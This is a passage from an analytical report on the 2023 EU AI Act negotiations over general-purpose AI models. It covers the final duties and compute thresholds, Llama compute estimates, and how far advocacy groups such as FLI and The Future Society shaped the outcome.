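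The Act needed the support of governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and these three countries have nearly half of that population. With one more government on their side, they could have blocked the Act. Parliament could also refuse to approve a text without the duties. Both sides had little time, because the European elections of June 2024 would bring in a new Parliament and a new Commission.

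### Codes of conduct and model cards

In their 2023 non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The compulsory part was a model card, a short document that might describe a model's size, intended use and limits, the results of bias studies, and any security red-teaming. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. The governments ruled out initial sanctions. Penalties might follow an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the breaches, but only after an impact assessment.

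The governments also opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models", so a start-up and OpenAI would have had the same light duties. Under the plan, the firm making the recruitment tool could have read what the developer chose to publish about bias. If the model card was poor, the firm could have reported the developer, but the developer would probably have faced no consequences for some years.

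Two German officials defended the paper. Wissing told Reuters, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), that Europe had to regulate applications, not technology, if it wanted to play "in the top AI league". Franziska Brantner, the state secretary for economic affairs, called the plan a balance between opportunities and risks. Voss replied that Parliament could not accept the plan, and wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act".

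The Commission circulated a softer compromise on 19 November. It spoke of "general-purpose AI models" and avoided the term "foundation models". Two unnamed officials told TIME that negotiators would probably work from this text after they had discussed it on 21 November. Parliament had not agreed to it, and its counter-proposal of 27 November, which Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes, went well beyond it:

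| Proposal | All foundation models | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish presidency, October | Documentation, evaluation, internal red-teaming | Red-teaming by outsiders as well |
| France, Germany and Italy, 18 November | Model cards and codes of conduct, without sanctions at first | Nothing extra |
| Commission, 19 November | Light rules, such as documentation | A non-binding code of conduct as well |
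| Parliament's negotiators, 27 November | A code of conduct and basic duties, such as technical information for other companies | Binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact |

At the 27 November meeting, the Spanish presidency made clear that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The meeting ended without progress, nine days before the last session.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

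Mensch argued against regulating foundation models in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He compared them to the programming language C, which also has no specific use of its own, and noted that the law bans malware written in C but not the language. The three governments likewise held that the risks lie in applications, which the Act's high-risk rules already covered.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered that developers sell access to models and therefore treat them as products. FLI repeated that only the developer can correct some faults, and added that few other products can give people instructions for writing malware or spreading a pathogen. Mensch's comparison with C is weakest here, because a C programmer has to supply both the harmful idea and the skill, while a language model can supply some of the skill and its developer can train it to refuse.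 The comparison works better for ordinary applications, where the same model may be harmless in one product and unfair in another. The governments' own model cards also covered bias studies and red-teaming, so the governments too accepted that developers should be responsible for some checks.

FLI objected to the cards because developers would be assessing themselves, as many already did. It also doubted that codes would bind anyone, since the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

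### Who would have paid?

The opponents' economic argument was that fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, so the Act would strengthen the American firms it was meant to restrain. Mensch told TIME that regulating only applications was "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture". On 23 November, DigitalEurope, whose members include Google and Apple as well as Airbus and SAP, published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) with 32 other associations. The paper cited Commission data to argue that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market.

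That figure concerns companies that sell AI-enabled products, such as the recruitment firm, not developers of foundation models. If anything, it supports the small firms' case for duties on developers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance and the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* made that case again during the trilogues.

The strictest tier would also have covered very few companies. The Future Society (TFS) estimated that it would cover about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would let competitors to the largest companies grow without onerous restrictions. For the lower tier, Stanford CRFM reviewed a list of disclosures and judged that most would cost a developer very little, because it already had the information. Describing the training data and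 the risks would cost somewhat more. These cost estimates were informal and left out lawyers' fees, and CRFM could not confidently estimate the upper tier's cost.

A small top tier does not fully address Mistral's objection, because Mistral wanted to compete with the largest developers and would have entered that tier if it succeeded. But by then it would have had the money to train a very expensive model, and Stanford CRFM expected compliance to cost little in comparison.

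A wish for technological independence lay behind the argument about costs. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," Habeck said. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought it far more likely that Europeans would build applications on American models. In that case, an exemption would mainly help the American developers, and European firms would have to carry the duties. If Mistral and Aleph Alpha did succeed, the exemption would have spared them and their larger American rivals the same work.

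### The campaign to keep the duties

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned mostly in public. Besides its reply to the three governments, it published a table comparing the proposals, and Risto Uuk wrote a commentary for Barron's. Uuk and Jaan Tallinn also argued in an opinion piece that leaving out foundation models would hurt start-ups, according to FLI's *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023). On 26 November, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued with O on X, objecting that former officeholders should not engage in political activities related to their old portfolio. Tegmark drew attention to O's two roles but did not address O's argument about costs.

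TFS worked less visibly. It held three video calls with commissioners' offices that autumn, while the Commission was drafting compromises, but there is no public record of what it asked for. Another catastrophic-risk group, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, offered negotiators ready-made paragraphs on the most advanced models in *AI Act Trilogue* (Bas, 2023). The Centre for Future Generations and ControlAI joined the campaign in its last weeks.

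Academics wrote to the governments concerned. On 26 November the philosopher Luciano Floridi and more than a dozen others sent an open letter to Macron, Scholz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. In the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), they argued that nobody knew who would monitor the codes, and that self-regulation would reward companies that spent little on it. Two days later a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure". Bengio said an exemption went "completely against the European values of protecting the public".

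Rights groups had a longer list of concerns. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments on 27 November to stop delaying the talks. About two weeks before the negotiations ended, FLI signed a joint letter with Avaaz, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a public service union and others. In Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, they demanded first that anyone using high-risk AI should assess its effect on fundamental rights, and second that negotiators should not settle for voluntary codes for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, the watchdog that supplied much of the evidence on industry's lobbying, also signed, so it was campaigning on the same side as FLI.

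Creators' organisations supported the duties mainly because they wanted to know whose work the developers had used for training. On 27 November, six technology associations responded in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that existing copyright law was sufficient.

ControlAI tried to show that voters cared by commissioning a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. The group also quoted an anonymous Parliament official who called the governments' move a "declaration of war". The poll is reasonable evidence of general sympathy for regulation, but few respondents can have had a firm view on the choice between codes and legal duties.

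### The last session

The presidency took a revised compromise to the governments' ambassadors on 1 December. When the final session opened on 6 December, the classification of high-risk systems, police use of AI, and foundation models still needed intensive mediation. Eunews (2023) called foundation models the real hurdle.

The dispute over general-purpose AI was the first major one that negotiators provisionally settled. They had terms by the early hours of Thursday 7 December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Reuters saw a document containing two of them: the Commission would keep a list of models that posed a systemic risk, and every developer of general-purpose AI would publish a detailed summary of the content used in training. The governments had accepted legal duties and a second tier, both of which France, Germany and Italy had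 opposed in their paper.

The talks then stalled over police use of AI. On 8 December, 70 civil society groups and 34 experts sent negotiators an urgent letter, Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), opposing what they considered dangerous and discriminatory policing. The institutions reached a political agreement that night.

The negotiators met behind closed doors, so it is hard to establish why the three governments gave way. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, had said in November that the main disputes were "interlinked" and that negotiators would have to solve them in parallel. Governments may therefore have accepted duties for model developers partly to get more of the exceptions for policing that Parliament was resisting.

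## What did the groups ask for in 2023, and what did the final law give them?

In the final law, the groups got binding duties for every developer of general-purpose AI models and extra duties for the most capable models, but no independent assessment before release. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wanted outside inspectors to certify these systems before they went on sale. Under the Act, developers test their own models, and the European Commission can step in if it has grounds to. FLI also did not get compulsory checks on customers or access for outside researchers. The Future Society (TFS) got closer to its plan, because the law sorts models into tiers using training compute.

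### FLI's requests to the negotiators

FLI published its requests in July 2023, the month after Parliament adopted its position. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) compared Parliament's text with the Council's, recommended wording from each and proposed some additional rules.

They wanted a single category of general-purpose AI, with the same duties throughout. Parliament had defined foundation models and general-purpose systems separately and put most of the duties on foundation models. Brakel and Uuk feared that a developer could escape those duties by selling only a finished product and barring European firms from building on the model. They classified Anthropic's Claude as a product of this kind and OpenAI's GPT-4 as a foundation model. They also objected to defining foundation models as trained on "broad data at scale", because developers might train later models in simulated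 environments with much less data.

Their most novel request was for "know your customer" checks, which are common in finance. A developer would have to find out what each business customer planned to do with the model, check regularly that the customer was keeping to the plan, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. In the recruitment example, the developer of the language model would have known that the software firm was ranking job applicants. Brakel and Uuk noted that Microsoft had proposed similar checks for sensitive areas and that OpenAI favoured them. Such checks suit companies that sell access to a model over the internet, but FLI's definition also covered open-source models. A developer that lets anyone download its model has no list of customers and cannot take the model back.

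FLI wanted the models to keep automatic logs as well, so that customers could report failures to the developer much as they report software bugs. It asked negotiators to delete the Council's exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. It also asked them to write the duties into the Act itself rather than leave them to an implementing act, which would take longer. Finally, it wanted the high-risk rules to cover harm to society as a whole. Its example was Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters before the Brexit referendum, which had arguably harmed the public more than any one voter.

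On enforcement, FLI supported Parliament's proposal for an AI Office and wanted it to be an independent EU body. Developers would tell the office about planned releases, and civil society would join the office's regular talks with developers. Vetted researchers would get access to advanced models, just as the Digital Services Act gives them access to large online platforms' data.

FLI again argued on economic grounds, saying that Europe's chances of catching up in AI would depend on computing power, data and talent, and that strict rules could help European firms build a reputation for safety. It cited commercial aviation, where the risk of dying fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5 per cent a year. The figures show that an industry can grow under heavy regulation, but aviation was already mature and had established safety tests, while general-purpose AI was still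 immature and lacked such tests.

### The Future Society's three tiers

TFS published its blueprint, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, on 27 September 2023, a few days before the trilogue at which the Commission suggested tiers. FLI wanted the same duties for all general-purpose AI, while TFS wanted them to grow with the risk. The Future Society first separated models from the generative AI systems that companies build on them, so that a firm with a chatbot would not have the same duties as the developer of the model inside it. It then divided the models in two:

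| Tier | Providers in September 2023 | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | More than 400 | The smallest set |
| Type-I general-purpose models | About 14 | A larger set |
| Type-II general-purpose models, the cutting edge | About 10 | The full set |

Six companies had models in both of the upper tiers, so the rules for models would have applied to about 18 developers in all.

The blueprint based a model's tier on how general its capabilities were, which TFS considered a fairly good predictor of risk. Until someone found a better measure, regulators could estimate generality from training compute. Developers already know this figure, and because computing is one of their main costs, they can predict it before training starts. The blueprint also proposed measures for enforcement, open-source models and products that combine several models.

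### The duties of every developer

The final rules on general-purpose models are in Articles 51 to 56. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties;
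- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of owners to reserve their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The software firm in the recruitment example can therefore expect documentation from the model's developer, although the developer may protect its trade secrets. The firm remains the provider of the high-risk tool. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This would probably include an employer that directly uses a general chatbot to rank applicants.

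Developers of open-source models don't have to supply either kind of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and publish its parameters (the numbers set during training) and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Article 54 also requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

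### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Recital 111*, that total includes the operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

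The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the upper tier if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this tier and keep it up to date.

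A model below the threshold can still enter the upper tier if the Commission designates it. The criteria in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission must also consider the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

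These criteria leave some room for Stanford CRFM's idea of judging models by their effect on society. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a mediocre model lacks those capabilities no matter how many people use it. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) identified the link between systemic risk and highly capable models as one of the agreement's difficulties.

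### The extra duties in the upper tier

*Article 55*, which FLI reproduces on its website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

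The Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice, which the Commission's AI Office had to prepare by May 2025. Until a European technical standard exists, developers can rely on an approved code to show that they comply. A developer that does not sign a code has the same duties and must show the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way.

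### Two Llama models and the threshold

Developers don't always publish their training compute, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training text can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

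Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion:

- Llama 2: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP
- Llama 3.1: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 2 used about a twelfth of the threshold compute, and Llama 3.1 used nearly four times the threshold. The formula leaves out synthetic data and may miss some fine-tuning, so the legal totals could be somewhat higher, but not by enough to move Llama 2 into the upper tier. Llama 2 is still a general-purpose model, since it is well above the 10^23 FLOP marker for such models given in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

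Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a year before the duties began to apply. The proposals of 2023 would have treated it very differently:

| Text | What Meta would have owed for Llama 3.1 | The same for Llama 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft, June | All the duties in Article 28b, including checks on data, evaluation with independent experts, quality management and registration | Yes |
| TFS's blueprint, September | Very probably the full set of duties | Perhaps |
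| France, Germany and Italy, November | A model card and a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Yes |
| Final law | The four general duties, notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No, only the general duties |

TFS's summary gives no compute figure for its top tier and names no companies in it. But TFS meant the tier for cutting-edge models, and Llama 3.1 used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model when the blueprint came out. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

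Meta lets people download both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. For Llama 3.1 this makes no difference under the final law, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models in the upper tier. For Llama 2, Meta would need only the copyright policy and the training summary if its licence qualified for the exemption. It is doubtful that the licence qualifies, because Meta sets conditions on the use of its models.

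### How many models pass the threshold?

When the Act entered into force in August 2024, eight models from seven developers were above the threshold for the upper tier, according to *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, which took the count from Epoch AI's estimates. That was slightly fewer developers than the ten or so that TFS had in mind.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models over the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. Many of these figures are rough because Epoch AI often had to work backwards from test scores when a developer published too little for a direct calculation. When Epoch AI checked this method against known cases, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The number of models over the threshold has certainly grown since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave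 a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

These totals do not equal the number of models with extra duties. The Act covers only models on the EU market, and Epoch AI's list includes Chinese models that may not be for sale there. A developer can also contest a model's classification.

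A fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. TFS had expected this and wanted regulators to update the measure. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission says it is reviewing it. A higher threshold would keep the tier small, but it would also free some developers from duties they have now.

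### Demands and results

| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in the Act itself, not in a later implementing act | FLI | **Granted**, with details left to codes of practice |
| One category of general-purpose AI, not limited to models trained on "broad data at scale" | FLI | **Granted** |
| No exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses | FLI | **Granted** |
| Provider's duties for a company that turns a general system into a high-risk one | FLI | **Granted** |
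| Separate treatment of models and the systems built on them | TFS | **Granted** |
| Tiers based on capability, with compute as a provisional measure | TFS | **Granted** |
| Rules that cover harm to society as a whole | FLI | **Granted in part**: in the definition of systemic risk, not in the high-risk rules |
| An independent EU agency | FLI | **Granted in part**: an AI Office inside the Commission |
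| Advance information about releases | FLI | **Granted in part**: notice that a model will pass the threshold, but no release plans |
| A place for civil society in regulators' talks with developers | FLI | **Granted in part**: seats on an advisory forum |
| Outside assessment before release | FLI | **Refused** |
| "Know your customer" checks | FLI | **Refused** |
| Automatic logging by developers of general-purpose AI | FLI | **Refused** |
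| Access to models for vetted researchers | FLI | **Refused** |

FLI did best where it backed wording that Parliament or the Council had already adopted. It also asked for customer checks and outside certification for general-purpose AI models, but neither institution had proposed these measures and the final law did not include them.

FLI's success in getting the exemption removed also achieved less than it appears to. The Council's clause would have let developers avoid the high-risk requirements by adding a sentence to their instructions, but the final law does not apply those requirements to general-purpose models. It imposes lighter duties, which developers cannot avoid in this way.

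The AI Office is similarly a compromise. A central regulator can build expertise that 27 national authorities would struggle to match. But the Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so it has none of the legal independence that FLI wanted. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's power to demand documents from any developer of general-purpose AI, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

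### Who checks a model before its release?

FLI wanted a notified body to examine each developer's quality management and technical documentation. It also wanted accredited auditors to test the models for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons and risks to society, and to certify each system before its developer could release it. FLI repeated its points about unexpected abilities and shared faults, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves acknowledged the need for independent audits before release.

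This was a strict demand by the AI Act's standards, since even the software firm behind the recruitment tool can assess its own product. FLI compared its proposal to the rules for real-time biometric identification, one of the few uses where the Act provided for outside assessment.

Milder versions had come close to adoption. Parliament's draft required independent experts to take part in evaluations, and the Spanish presidency's October plan included having approved outsiders test the most capable models by attacking them. The final Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model but not to involve anyone else. Only Recital 114 mentions outsiders, referring to "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty, and this one allows internal testing. The news site The Decoder also concluded that the Act did not provide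 for external audits, when it reported that the first draft of the Code of Practice would add them.

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. In July 2026 it adopted the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can request the same access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. When it chooses experts, it must consider their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

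The same rules let the Commission keep a model off the market if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. The Commission could in principle use this power to block a release, but developers do not have to wait for its approval.

FLI's scheme would have required the developer to satisfy an outsider before every release. Under the final law, the Commission has to find a reason to examine a model, and it may find one only after people have started using it. But certification depends on reliable tests and people qualified to run them. Google had argued that qualified testers were scarce, and in 2023 nobody had established reliable tests for the most serious risks, so a certificate might have reassured the public without giving it much information. Parliament's requirement for independent experts in evaluations would have avoided most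 of this problem, because it added outside scrutiny without making a release depend on passing a test.

### What industry won

The companies avoided outside inspections and won their main argument of 2022, that a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself. The high-risk rules apply only when someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose AI in the final Act and found that most oblige developers to give information to authorities or to companies building on the model. For developers below the upper tier, the only duty beyond disclosure is to adopt a copyright policy. The final law dropped Parliament's proposed checks on data for bias and its requirement to register every foundation model. Developers have to give the public only a summary of the content used for training, so journalists and campaigners will see little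 of what companies tell the AI Office.

Several narrower requests succeeded at least in part. Google (2023) cautioned against a framework with too many tiers and opposed a tier for widely used systems, and the number of users is now only one of the Commission's criteria. Google also proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models, but without binding duties behind it. Parliament would have made developers limit their energy use, but the final law only requires them to document it. Microsoft asked to exempt models that a company keeps off the market, and the Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they go on sale.

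But industry lost several important points. Google failed to stop the compute threshold, and Microsoft failed to limit the rules to the most capable models. The final law still requires a summary of training content, which all three big companies had resisted, though Bommasani and colleagues note that the summary no longer has to cover copyright specifically. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, up from 2 per cent or €10 million in Parliament's draft.

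Mistral AI benefits from the open-source exemption for its smaller models, but Mistral Large was among the eight models over the threshold for the upper tier in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate is imprecise and close enough to the threshold that the true figure could be below it.

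## How much of the result can be credited to the advocacy?

FLI probably helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT made the subject famous. There is much less evidence that FLI or TFS supplied the wording of the law. Both groups worked to keep the duties on general-purpose AI in late 2023, but Parliament's negotiators had refused to drop those duties before most of the public campaign began. Industry and national governments had more influence than either group on how strict the duties became.

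### What would show influence

The law contains much of what FLI and TFS asked for, but lawmakers may have wanted the same things anyway. A group may also ask for something because it expects lawmakers to agree. The changes to the Commission's draft are also unremarkable, since such drafts often change whether or not a group like FLI gets involved. When Brakel and Uuk took questions online in January 2022, one participant cited a 2019 study by Rauh of 2,200 Commission proposals, which suggested that proposals from the department behind the AI Act had a 40 to 55 per cent chance of becoming law as first written.

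Distinctive wording that appeared in a group's paper before it appeared in a draft would be better evidence of influence, as would testimony from the people who wrote the drafts. Timing can rule out rival causes that came after the text was finished. If a government changed its position soon after meeting a group, and little else had happened in between, the meeting would be a plausible cause.

### What FLI claims and what others said

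The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its strongest claim to credit in its *2022 Annual Report*, where it said it was especially proud of its "instrumental role" in ensuring that the Act dealt adequately with general-purpose AI. It supported the claim with a sequence of events in which FLI sent recommendations to the Commission in August 2021, Slovenia proposed to exclude these systems, FLI kept "educating policymakers", and France introduced duties in May 2022. The passage is headed "Advising the EU Presidency", but FLI did not name the officials it advised or anything they changed as a result. FLI also wrote, incorrectly, that the French provisions were part of the Act that Parliament passed in June 2023. Parliament only adopted a negotiating position that month, with its own set of duties in Article 28b.

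FLI has usually claimed less. After two parliamentary committees approved their draft in May 2023, Jones (2023) welcomed it in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* as "in line with our 2021 position paper", wording that claims agreement but not influence. In its *2023 Annual Report*, FLI wrote that it "helped shape" European legislation, and it used the same words about the Act in its *2024 Annual Report*. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) shared the credit for the August 2021 warning with "other stakeholders".

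Advocacy groups have an obvious reason to present their results favorably to donors, whereas Politico had less reason to flatter FLI. According to NEWS.am's summary, Politico reported in November 2022 that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side. Some people worried that FLI distracted lawmakers from more pressing problems, but most thought it had been effective.

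Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss who had praised FLI's expertise, also told Politico that its staff "raise a lot of good points". This is the best testimony in FLI's favour, because Zenner was working on the text at the time and did not agree with FLI on everything. But the praise was general, and Zenner did not name a clause that Parliament had changed because of FLI.

Politico's most specific example concerns the ban on manipulative AI, not general-purpose AI. The Commission's draft banned AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" methods, and Brakel thought the word left loopholes. By January 2022, Brakel and Uuk had argued in the press that the ban should cover more kinds of manipulation and take account of harm to society. By November 2022, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, was pushing for a broader ban, and the final Act also bans "purposefully manipulative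 or deceptive techniques". This sequence is consistent with FLI having had some influence, but the weakness was plain to any close reader of the clause, and Tudorache may have noticed it independently.

### Putting general-purpose AI on the agenda

FLI's submission of August 2021 came three months before the Council's first text on general-purpose AI and fifteen months before ChatGPT. But many accounts treat the rules as a response to ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory, for example, places the Council's proposal just after ChatGPT's launch, although the governments' ambassadors had approved the text before the launch.

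However, the dates are not evidence of FLI's influence alone. Researchers at Stanford University published their paper on foundation models in the same month as FLI's submission, and Brakel and Uuk quoted it on the EA Forum to support their argument about bias. FLI was partly passing on an academic argument to officials who might never have read a long technical paper. This was useful, but the argument would have existed without FLI.

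The first result also went against FLI, since Slovenia responded to the problem by proposing to exempt the developers. FLI called this regrettable in its 2022 report. Uuk now describes the Slovenian draft as the earliest hint that these models might need their own treatment. That view has some merit, because the clause gave other governments a text to amend. Warnings like FLI's may even have prompted the exemption, if officials noticed the gap and settled the matter in the developers' favour. But if an exemption counts as a success for FLI, almost any mention of general-purpose AI would have too.

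The French reversal is the strongest evidence of FLI's influence. By January 2022, FLI's team had been in contact with France, which had just taken over the Council presidency. FLI published its four draft provisions in March. Its president, Max Tegmark, also testified about general-purpose AI at a hearing in Parliament that year. France proposed duties for developers in May. This sequence is roughly what one would expect if FLI's contacts had persuaded France.

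The result is also what one would expect if the advocacy had made little difference. Many governments and parliamentary committees had already responded to the Slovenian clause. Companies that build on other firms' models had a financial reason to want duties for the developers of those models. FLI used the same commercial argument, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. By November 2023 France was leading the opposition to such duties, which counts against the idea that FLI had won over the French government. More probably, the presidency was looking for a text that most governments could accept, though FLI's draft articles might have helped it write one.

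FLI had also planned to work with the Czech government, but no evidence links this to the Czech presidency's decision to keep the principle that developers should have duties. Research on lobbying of the Council has focused more on companies. Padeiro's master's dissertation, for instance, examines how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft tried to influence the Council's position on the Act. Because it covers only these companies, it cannot show how much their opponents mattered.

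ChatGPT explains more of what happened in Parliament. Uuk concedes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore" and that the resulting urgency shaped Parliament's rules for foundation models. The rapporteurs also had their own aims. They presented their broader proposal on general-purpose AI on 14 March 2023, eight days before FLI published its open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, which more than 33,000 people eventually signed. In April, the rapporteurs and ten other members of Parliament published a letter that was partly a reply to FLI's. They found some of FLI's statements alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. FLI therefore had the lawmakers' attention, but they had begun writing these rules before the pause letter appeared.

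Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor on the Commission's expert group, proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the group's other members did not take the idea seriously. Less than five years later, negotiators were discussing special rules for models that people "may not yet" fully understand. Groups like FLI had given similar warnings throughout, so the main change was probably in the technology and public opinion.

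FLI's reach helped keep the subject in front of officials. By its own count, its website on the Act had attracted more than 250,000 unique visitors and its newsletter had nearly 14,000 subscribers when it wrote its 2022 report. The staff who worked on EU advocacy cost about $440,000, or about 10 per cent of that year's $4.4 million in expenses, which is far below the maximum that FLI's audited accounts imply.

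ChatGPT would very probably have brought general-purpose AI into Parliament's debates in 2023 even without FLI. But Parliament would have had less preparatory work to draw on, and the Council might have entered the final negotiations with the Slovenian exemption or no text on the subject. FLI was among the earliest and most persistent of several groups that made these outcomes less likely.

### Shaping the wording

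FLI's definition of general-purpose AI may have been a source for the Council's. FLI's paper of March 2022 and the French Council presidency's definition of May 2022, which *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes, both use the phrase "perform generally applicable functions" and give much the same examples.

But the Slovenian draft had already used this phrase in November 2021, so FLI and France were both reusing the Council's language. FLI itself added the idea that a system's abilities should be decisive, and France did not adopt that idea.

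The final law went back to abilities, but much of its wording has a different origin:

| Text | How it describes general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Stanford researchers, August 2021 | trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale"; adaptable to "a wide range of downstream tasks" |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | "able to perform generally applicable functions" |
| FLI, March 2022 | the same phrase, plus several intended and unintended purposes |
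| French draft, May 2022 | "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | trained on "broad data at scale"; adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Final law, 2024 | "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", including where developers trained it "using self-supervision at scale" |

In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its own training data, such as the next word in a sentence. Two groups of writers are very unlikely to come up with the phrase "self-supervision at scale" independently. Judging by the wording, the Stanford researchers have a much stronger claim to the definition than FLI does.

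The closest match between a specific FLI request and the adopted definition concerns training data. In July 2023, five months before the deal, FLI objected to Parliament's definition because developers might train future models on much less data. It asked that training on a large amount of data no longer be a condition. The final law makes it an example instead, introduced by the words "including where". This is some evidence of FLI's influence, although the drafters could have seen the same problem without FLI.

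Even an exact match would not prove who wrote a phrase first. Pagliari and Young's *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups* uses software to find passages that different groups reused in their letters to policymakers. Lobby groups forward talking points to their allies and send joint letters, so a phrase may pass through several organisations before it reaches a drafter. FLI's letter of October 2022 had nine other signatories, any of whom could have repeated its arguments elsewhere.

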